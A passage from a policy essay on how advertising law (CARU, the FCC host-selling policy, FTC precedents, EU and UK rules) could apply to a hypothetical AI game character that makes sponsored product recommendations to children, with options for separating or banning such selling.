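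A developer can easily block a billboard ad for players under 13. To block Pip's sponsored remark, the developer would have to recognise it as advertising and remove the drink company's instruction for those players. A dishonest developer could leave the instruction in. CARU recommended that Roblox set up monitoring to enforce its standards, but a moderator who inspected only the game's posters and videos would miss Pip's remark.

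### AI products and recent advertising cases

CARU has published decisions on at least two generative AI products for children. KidGeni, a website that turned children's descriptions into pictures, had no privacy policy when CARU opened its inquiry and did not get parents' consent before collecting personal information. BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit Finds KidGeni in Violation of COPPA* (2024) reports that other companies were tracking the site's users for advertising. CARU told KidGeni not to train AI models on what children typed, and the company promised to comply.

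The other product is an app whose talking character, Buddy the Robot, is much more like Pip. Buddy teaches English to children under 12, and parents downloaded the app 20 million times in a year. BBB National Programs' *Following Children's Advertising Review Unit Inquiry, Buddy AI Comes into Compliance* (2025) reports that CARU again found problems with privacy notices and parental consent, which the company fixed during the investigation. CARU made no finding about advertising in either case, and nothing suggests that Buddy recommended products for money. No known CARU decision concerns what an AI character said on a sponsor's behalf.

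CARU's recent advertising cases concern human influencers. In 2024 it examined the YouTube channel of Vlad and Niki, two young brothers with 118 million subscribers. Advertising Law Updates' *CARU Recommends Children's YouTube Channel Include Material Connection Disclosure* reports that CARU asked whether the channel had ties to products it featured and whether it disclosed those ties clearly enough for its audience.

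In September 2025 CARU reviewed YouTube star MrBeast and his snack company, Feastables, and found unlabelled advertising in video descriptions and pinned comments, according to Kelley Drye's *MrBeast Serves up a Feast of Issues for CARU*. RICentral's *Children's Advertising Review Unit Recommends MrBeastYouTube LLC and Feastables Improve Ad Disclosures* (2025) reports that CARU also objected to a large countdown timer with the words "Time is Running Out" because it pressured children to buy. Pip could create the same pressure by saying that only one can was left.

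| Case | Main problem | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Tilting Point, 2022 | Ads that resembled the game; children's data | Company made changes; later paid $500,000 to settle privacy claims |
| Walmart, 2023 | Complaint about unlabelled ads in a game | CARU refused to act; Walmart removed the game |
| Roblox, 2023 | Undisclosed ads and paid influencers | Company accepted some recommendations |
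| KidGeni, 2024 | Children's data in an AI art tool | Company promised to comply |
| Vlad and Niki, 2024 | Unclear ties to featured products | CARU recommended disclosures |
| Buddy AI, 2025 | Children's data in an AI tutor | Company made changes |
| MrBeast and Feastables, 2025 | Unlabelled ads and sales pressure | CARU recommended labels and other changes |

### How often CARU acts, and how fast

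CARU's web page doesn't list its annual number of advertising cases, compliance rate or referral rate. CARU made at least six decisions on advertising in games and online videos between 2022 and 2025, or about one and a half a year. Four are in the table, and the other two concern a Bratz app and the game company Gameloft. The total number of advertising cases is higher, since CARU also reviews toy commercials and other ads, but it is still very small compared with the number of games and channels that children use.

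Most companies in these cases cooperated at least in part. This is weak evidence of lasting compliance, because agreeing is easy and CARU mostly reports what a company has promised or changed by the day of the decision. Nobody has published a check of whether the labels were still there a year later. A high compliance rate among companies that CARU has contacted is also not evidence that the companies it has never looked at comply.

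Some CARU cases are slow. National Law Review's *CARU Settles With KidGeni AI Platform Over Alleged Privacy Violations* (2024) reports that CARU began looking at KidGeni in August 2023, a year before its decision. A game can gain and lose most of its players in that time, and a sponsor's campaign may last only a few weeks. But companies often fix a problem once they receive CARU's letter, so children may benefit well before CARU publishes anything.

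CARU's only real threat is to refer a company to the FTC, and the results of referrals can vary widely. BBB National Programs' *Decision Summaries* records that in July 2017 CARU referred Genesis Toys, the maker of the talking doll Cayla, after the company failed to give a proper answer to a privacy inquiry. The FTC never announced a case against it. In March 2019 CARU referred HyperBeard, the maker of the mobile game *KleptoCats*, which had ignored its questions. In June 2020 the FTC announced a settlement under which HyperBeard paid $150,000 over its collection of children's data.

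When HyperBeard was referred to the FTC, JD Supra told companies that the agency gives such cases priority. But both referrals were about privacy. A referral over Pip's hidden sponsor would probably end like the FTC's influencer cases, with an order and no fine. The developer's lawyer would know this before deciding how to answer CARU's first letter.

### For and against self-regulation

CARU's main advantage is that it can write specific rules without waiting for a court case or a new law. It addressed non-player characters in October 2023, more than a year and a half before *Fortnite* players were talking to Darth Vader. It can also object to a tiny label or a badly placed exit button without proving in court that the design deceived anyone. Its instructions are practical enough for a programmer to follow.

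Lawyers who advise advertisers welcome early guidance from self-regulators. In an article on the 2022 warning, JD Supra argued that self-regulators should give advice before the government makes formal rules, but hoped for more guidance that did not come "via a rush to bring cases". Companies would naturally prefer guidance before cases. CARU has mostly taken that approach with AI characters, so after three years of guidance, no decision shows how any of it applies to a sponsored conversation.

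Industry involvement helps because toy and game companies know how their products work and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. However, they are unlikely to propose a rule that would end a profitable kind of advertising. CARU's record doesn't suggest that it automatically protects its supporters. It ruled against a game built around SpongeBob, whose owner, Paramount, is on its current list of supporters, although the company it criticised was only the licensee. The Walmart case is more troubling, and CARU could reduce the problem by having someone outside the organisation handle complaints about products it has certified.

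CARU's Guidelines stop applying when a child turns 13, although some teenagers still need the protection. BBB National Programs has separate recommendations for companies about teenagers, which are also voluntary and deal mainly with privacy.

The biggest weakness in CARU's enforcement is that a company can keep the money it earned from an undisclosed ad. Suppose the drink company pays Pip's developer $200,000 for a three-month campaign and CARU's letter arrives in the second month. The developer could apologise and add a spoken notice for players under 13, and CARU could praise its cooperation in the decision. The developer would keep the $200,000, and the children who had already heard about the drink would never learn that someone had paid for the advice.

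## Rules that forbid or separate selling by characters instead of labelling it

A disclosure rule lets Pip recommend the soft drink as long as players learn about the payment. American television has had a stricter rule for children's programmes since 1974, which forbids a programme's own characters from selling to the children watching it, even if the selling is labelled as advertising.

### Host selling on television

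Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, to remove all commercials from children's programmes. The FCC refused but agreed to some limits. One was a policy against host selling, which the FCC defined as "the use of program characters to promote products" (Campbell, 2006, *Restricting the Marketing of Junk Food to Children*).

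The FCC gave two reasons. Young children already have trouble telling a programme from a commercial, and this is harder when the same character appears in both. Children also come to trust a programme's characters, so they are likely to take a sales pitch as "advice from a friend".

A label might reduce the confusion, but a child who knows that a friend is advertising may still take the friend's word for it. The policy therefore lets a cereal company advertise to the same children during the same programme only if somebody other than the character does the selling.

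The policy covers only the programme in which a character appears and the commercials next to it. The FCC also had doubts about letting characters sell during other programmes, since children would trust them there too. But it worried that small stations with few staff could not avoid using their children's presenters in other commercials. Campbell pointed out that by 2006 stations rarely made their own children's programmes, so this reason no longer applied.

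The FCC has interpreted the policy broadly. It covers cartoon characters as well as human presenters, and a commercial can break it just by using the same type of animation as the programme. In a fact sheet, the FCC adds that even a non-commercial station can break the policy if it uses characters from a children's programme to thank a sponsor in an announcement next to that programme.

The FCC admonished one station for showing a Honey Nut Cheerios commercial with Sonic the Hedgehog during Sonic's own programme, and another for showing a cereal commercial with Looney Tunes characters during a block of Warner Brothers children's programmes. A reprimand is a mild punishment, but the policy can also stop a programme before it airs. In 1992, the Fox network considered a cartoon series about Chester Cheetah, a snack company's mascot. It dropped the idea after campaigners asked the FCC to declare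 that the series would break its rules on separating programmes from advertising.

Those rules also effectively ban product placement in programmes made for children aged 12 and under. They don't apply to programmes made for a general audience, even if many children watch, which is why the judges on *American Idol* could sip Coca-Cola. Pip's game is open to all ages, so even if the FCC regulated games, its developer could argue that the rules didn't apply to it.

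Campbell notes that the FCC has no authority over product placement in video games, and Wiley Connect's *FTC Hosts Event to Examine Children's Advertising in Digital Media* (2022) says that the agency's children's television rules do not extend to digital media. The closest the FCC came to regulating digital media was a 2004 rule on children's programmes that display the address of a website where their characters sell things. The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television; Cable Operators* (2006) narrowed that rule and exempted some websites run by other companies.

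The gap has grown as children have moved online. Campbell argues in *Rethinking Children's Advertising Policies for the Digital Age* that many videos on the YouTube Kids app would break the FCC's rules if a television channel showed them. If Pip had a children's television series, the character could not sell the drink during an episode, but in the game Pip can discuss it with the same child for half an hour.

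### Spider-Man's vitamins and Popeye's telephone line

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive advertising in any medium, including games. In 1977 it acted against Hudson Pharmaceutical, which sold Spider-Man Vitamins with the superhero's endorsement. Spider-Man was also appearing in a popular children's television programme, and according to Campbell, the FTC alleged that using him in commercials could blur the line between programme and advertising and take advantage of children's trust in him. The company agreed to an order that stopped it from advertising the vitamins to children.

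The FTC's case against the Spider-Man vitamin ads did not depend on a hidden sponsor, since anyone could see that Spider-Man was advertising vitamins. It therefore supports action against Pip even if the developer labels every recommendation, while none of the FTC's later influencer cases support action against labelled recommendations.

This precedent is weak, however, because it is almost 50 years old and the company settled, so no court ruled on the theory. Children can also harm themselves by taking too many vitamins, which made the advertising more worrying than an ad for a soft drink.

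Campbell found no later FTC case against character marketing to children as of 2006, but the agency did act in the early 1990s against companies that sold telephone calls with characters. Beales's *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* describes television ads in which Popeye, Santa Claus and the Easter Bunny urged children to call them. A call typically cost $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each minute after that, so a ten-minute call would have added $6.05 to a parent's phone bill.

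The FTC argued that this was unfair because parents had no way to refuse the charge. It did not object to the characters themselves. FTC Commissioner Roscoe Starek recalled in 1997 that the settlements required each call to begin with a warning that it cost money, and children without permission could hang up during a free period. After those settlements, Congress went further with a 1992 law. The rule that followed bars companies from advertising paid telephone services to children under 12 unless the services are educational.

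Pip could resemble Popeye's telephone line if a child could order the drink by talking to Pip and the developer charged a parent's card. If the child only asks for the drink at the supermarket, the parent can say no, so the FTC would have to rely on the trust theory from the Spider-Man case.

### The attempt to stop television advertising to young children

A year after that case, the FTC made a far more ambitious proposal. Three advocacy groups had asked it to act on advertising for sugary foods, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration supported them because of the damage to children's teeth. Westen (2006), who had been in charge of developing the proposal, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that people later called it the most radical initiative any agency had conceived.

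The FTC proposed banning all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand what advertising is for, which at first meant those under eight. For audiences with many children aged 8 to 11, it proposed banning ads for the foods worst for teeth. Companies could have advertised other sugary foods to these audiences only if they also paid for health messages to balance the ads.

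The reaction nearly destroyed the agency. *The Washington Post*, usually a supporter, wrote that the proposal would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". Congress let the agency's funding lapse in 1980, which briefly shut it down, and did not formally reauthorise it for 14 years.

In 1981, after reading more than 60,000 pages of comments, the FTC's staff recommended dropping the proposal because they could not find a workable ban. They still concluded that children aged six and under could not understand or evaluate advertising, so giving them more information would not help either.

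The main difficulty was that everyone watching a television programme sees the same commercials. A ban covering only programmes whose audience was at least 30% young children would have affected one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. Lowering the threshold to 20% would have covered 24 programmes, mostly on weekend mornings, when young children did 13% of their viewing. The ban would then have removed only a small part of the advertising they saw, and up to 80% of the audience for those programmes would have been older.

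Beales, who headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau when he wrote this history in 2004, uses these figures to argue against banning food advertising to children. He had also analysed children's exposure to advertising for the original proceeding, so he knew the evidence well but was not neutral.

The figures are much less persuasive when applied to Pip, because a game developer can let Pip recommend the drink to a 30-year-old while stopping it from mentioning the drink to a six-year-old in the same shop. The developer doesn't need a threshold for the whole audience, but does need to know or estimate each player's age.

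### What the FTC can still do

Foote and Mnookin (1980), in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, point out that the FTC based its proposal mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents, rather than on the established law of deception. Congress responded to that choice with the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, which bars the FTC from making any rule in the 1978 proceeding, or in a "substantially similar proceeding", on the ground that advertising to children is unfair. Congress also barred the agency for three years from starting any new advertising rule based on unfairness, then kept extending that wider ban until 1994.

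The Act still limits the FTC's authority to make rules on children's advertising, but only rules based on unfairness, so the FTC could make one based on deception. Campbell describes the limit too broadly in writing that Congress took away the FTC's authority to make rules on advertising to children. The FTC can also bring cases over unfair advertising against individual companies, as it did over Popeye's telephone line. Congress can also authorise a particular rule, as it did for those calls and for children's online privacy.

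It is unclear whether a rule against selling by AI characters would be "substantially similar" to the 1978 proposal. Inside Privacy's *FTC Hosts Event Regarding Children's Experiences with Digital Advertising* reports that speakers at the FTC's 2022 workshop discussed whether the Act could limit rules on digital advertising. The FTC could argue that the old proposal covered nearly all television advertising to young children, while the new rule would cover only one sales method. Opponents would reply that both assume young children cannot protect themselves from advertising.

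A rule based on deception would avoid that dispute. The Network for Public Health Law (2022) wants the FTC to use this approach for unhealthy food advertised during children's programmes. But the agency's staff have made this harder for hidden product placement. In 2005 they refused to investigate product placement on television, partly because most placements make no objective claim about the product, a reason the FTC repeated in its 2015 statement. Pip's offer to tired players would be easier to challenge than those placements.

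The FTC would also have to show that the practice is widespread before making an ordinary rule against it. No example is publicly known so far, so individual cases are more realistic.

Beales thinks the FTC has succeeded when it has dealt with practices that parents could not prevent or control, such as telephone charges and the secret collection of children's data. He contrasts these with television commercials for sweet cereal, which parents can see and turn off. By that test, Pip's private recommendation is closer to the telephone charges, because a parent in the next room may never know about it.

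### European and British law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unlawful. One is an advertisement that directly urges children to buy a product or to persuade their parents to buy it, and labelling the ad doesn't make it lawful. The list also bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content and search results that hide payment for a higher position. More generally, a company misleads consumers if it hides its commercial intent and this is likely to affect what they buy.

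Courts and regulators have ruled that game companies broke the ban on urging children to buy products. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against the publisher of the online game *Runes of Magic* over an ad that used youthful slang to urge players to "pimp" their characters. In 2015, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority ruled against *Moshi Monsters* and *Bin Weevils* for pressing children to buy memberships.

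If Pip told a child "ask your mum to get you one", the developer would clearly break this rule. "There is always a cold can under the counter" might not break it, because it is an offer and not an instruction. A developer could write hints that get the same result without telling the child to buy anything. Some would still be unlawful because they hide their commercial purpose, but a labelled hint might be allowed.

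European television law is closer to the FCC's approach. It bans product placement in children's programmes, but it doesn't cover an ordinary video game.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, the use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. The ban applies when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, but the platform does not have to collect extra data to find out. The ban could apply to a platform such as *Roblox*, but it may not cover a game without user-made content.

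Even on a platform, the ban would stop only some of Pip's selling. If Pip recommends the drink because its notes show that a 12-year-old is often tired, the platform is arguably using a profile. But this ban does not cover recommending the drink to everyone who enters the shop, because that involves no profiling.

Two parts of the EU's AI Act also matter for Pip. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit age-related vulnerabilities, in ways that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Selling someone one can of soft drink would probably not fall under this ban, but a companion that talked a lonely teenager into spending hundreds of euros might. The Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026, but it does not require anyone to name a sponsor.

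The European Commission has been preparing another law, the Digital Fairness Act, on matters such as manipulative design, influencer marketing and in-game purchases. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, so for now Pip's developer has to follow the existing rules.

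After leaving the EU, the UK kept the ban on directly urging children to buy. Since April 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. This is a much stronger threat than the FTC's usual order for a first deceptive act, which carries no fine.

The Committee of Advertising Practice, which writes the UK's advertising code, also has guidance on online marketing to children under 12. If an ad is highly immersive or closely integrated with the surrounding content, the committee wants a prominent disclosure that interrupts the child and identifies the advertiser and the ad's commercial purpose. Stopping the game before Pip's pitch, much like the ad break that An and Stern tested, might meet this standard, but a line of small text over Pip's head would not.

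Since January 2026, the UK has banned paid online advertising of identifiable "less healthy" food and drink, whatever the viewer's age. Companies with fewer than 250 employees are exempt. If a sugary drink's recipe fell within the rules and its maker was not exempt, the maker could not pay for Pip to recommend it to British players. It could still pay for an ad that promoted only its brand, so Pip might be able to wear the company's cap.

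### Age limits on advertising

Companies have also set their own limits. *Roblox* bars advertising to players under 13, and OpenAI doesn't show ads in ChatGPT to users who say they are under 18 or who its software predicts are minors. The software uses signals such as the account's age and the times of day the user is active. Adults wrongly treated as minors can verify their age, for example with a selfie. *Roblox* has required an age check for chat since January 2026, usually by estimating age from a video of the player's face.

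Some proposals in the United States would go further. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors at all, which would also prevent the companions from selling to them. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California ballot measure that included a ban on advertising targeted at children. Whether such a ban would affect Pip depends on what counts as "targeted", since a paid remark made to every player might not.

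The age at which protection ends varies widely.

| Rule or policy | Ages protected | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| FTC rule on paid telephone services | Under 12 | Advertising for most such services |
| UK guidance on online marketing | Under 12 | Immersive ads without a strong disclosure |
| FCC host-selling policy | 12 and under | Selling by a programme's own characters |
| *Roblox* advertising rules | Under 13 | Advertising |
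| *Genshin Impact* settlement | Under 16 | Purchases without a parent's consent |
| Digital Services Act | Under 18 | Ads based on profiling |
| ChatGPT advertising policy | Under 18 | Advertising |

A 14-year-old is too old to be covered by the first four rules. Yet van Reijmersdal found that some children of 13 and 14 still don't recognize that advertising is meant to persuade them, so a limit of 13 fits the research on television commercials better than the research on promotion inside games and videos.

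### Three ways to change Pip's shop

The developer could stop Pip from selling anything to children. To do this properly for players in the protected age group, the developer would have to remove the instruction to mention the drink, the sponsored page in the item guide, any saved notes about the drink, and the quest to fetch a crate.

A second option follows the FCC's policy and leaves the selling to the drink company's own character behind the door at the back of the shop. This salesman would need a different name, voice and appearance. The FCC's experience suggests that he shouldn't be animated in the same style as Pip, which the FCC treats as host selling, and that Pip shouldn't introduce him. If Pip said "My friend in the back has something cold for you", the child's trust in Pip would carry over to the salesman.

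Unlike a 30-second television commercial, a talking salesman could also become the child's friend. If he remembers the child's birthday and helps with difficult quests, the child may trust him as much as Pip within a few months. The developer could prevent this by giving him a short script, no memory of earlier visits and nothing to do except sell the drink. These limits would protect the child partly by making him duller than Pip.

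The developer could also keep information about payment away from the system that chooses recommendations. Qiu and Mei report that Perplexity says it ranks product listings by algorithm and doesn't let advertisers pay to appear among related products. This could work well for an assistant. The model would compare tents by price, weight and reviews, while a separate system sold labelled ads beside the answer.

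Removing the sponsor's name from the model's instructions isn't enough. If the developer tests 20 versions of Pip and keeps the one that earns the most commission, that version may still favour the sponsor's products. The developer would also have to choose between versions without looking at revenue, for example by asking players whether the advice was useful.

An auditor could test whether a recommender has access to payment information by changing which products are sponsored. If 3 of 12 drinks in a test catalogue have sponsors, the auditor could move the sponsorships to three other drinks and run the same conversations again. A recommender that has no access to payment information should recommend each drink about as often as before.

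Pip is a poor candidate for this approach, because a shopkeeper in a fantasy game has little reason to recommend a real drink. Without the payment, Pip would mostly talk about lanterns and potions. The sponsor would get almost nothing for its money, so the developer would probably have to offer it a poster or a salesman instead.

### Objections and replies

Developers would earn less, and some might have to charge players or make fewer free games. Broadcasters made the same objection in 1978, when advertising paid for children's television. The programmes young children liked best would have lost the most money under a ban. Suppose Pip's sponsor pays $200,000 and 30% of the players are under 13. If the price falls in proportion to the audience, removing those children would cost the developer $60,000.

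A separate seller would recover some of that money. The host-selling policy never stopped companies from buying ordinary commercials in children's programmes. The sponsor would probably pay less for the salesman than for Pip, since people were far more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant argued for it. But part of the lost value comes from a child's misplaced trust, which the rule is meant to protect.

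In the United States, a ban would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Central Hudson*, the government may ban advertising that is misleading or promotes something illegal. It may restrict other advertising only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

Campbell argues that characters who sell to children mislead them, so the government could ban the practice without meeting the rest of the test. If a court disagreed, the government would need evidence that a ban protects children and that a milder rule would not. The weak effect of labels on what people choose would help show that a milder rule is not enough. But a court might ask why the government could not just require a separate salesman, so separation is easier to defend than a complete ban.

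In *Lorillard* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools, partly because it also kept lawful information from adults. A game can avoid that problem by changing only what Pip says to children. In *Ohralik* (1978), the Court let Ohio punish a lawyer who had approached young accident victims in person, because such a pitch pressures people to answer at once. A conversation with Pip is more like that pitch than like a billboard.

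The host-selling policy's survival doesn't guarantee that a ban would survive, because the FCC's 2006 order relied on the courts' willingness to allow more regulation of broadcasting than of other media. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), which compares the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy with the failed plan of 1978, points out that the Supreme Court gives video games full First Amendment protection. That protection covers the story Pip tells, but not necessarily a paid offer of a real drink, which is commercial speech wherever it appears. Beales notes that an industry's own code doesn't have to satisfy the First Amendment, so *Roblox* could adopt a ban that Congress might have to defend in court for years.

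Age checks make mistakes. Suppose a game has a million players, 300,000 of them under 13, and its software correctly identifies 95% of the children but also treats 10% of the older players as children. Pip would still sell to 15,000 children, and 70,000 older players would miss the promotion. Selling to a child is the more serious error, since an adult who never hears about a soft drink loses very little. The developer should therefore treat players as children when the software is unsure.

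More accurate age estimates may require more personal data, including images of children's faces. The developer can avoid collecting this data by keeping sales out of Pip's conversations with all players and putting the separate salesman in every version of the game. A player's age would then not affect what Pip says, although some children would still visit the salesman.

Companies could also avoid a rule about sponsors by selling their own products. Pip could recommend a gold-plated lantern that the developer sells for real money, or the drink company could buy the game, without any outside sponsor paying. The host-selling policy is harder to avoid because it depends on which character is selling, whoever owns the product. A similar rule for games would stop Pip from selling the lantern to children, but the developer could still list it in an ordinary shop menu with the price in dollars.

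Exceptions for a company's own characters need care. Campbell would exempt mascots such as Tony the Tiger, which companies create for advertising, because they are less likely to confuse children than characters from a story. That made sense in 2006 for a cartoon tiger on a cereal box, but a drink company could now build a mascot that chats with a child every day, helps with homework and mentions the drink once a week. The child would first meet the mascot as an advertisement but would soon have other reasons to trust it.
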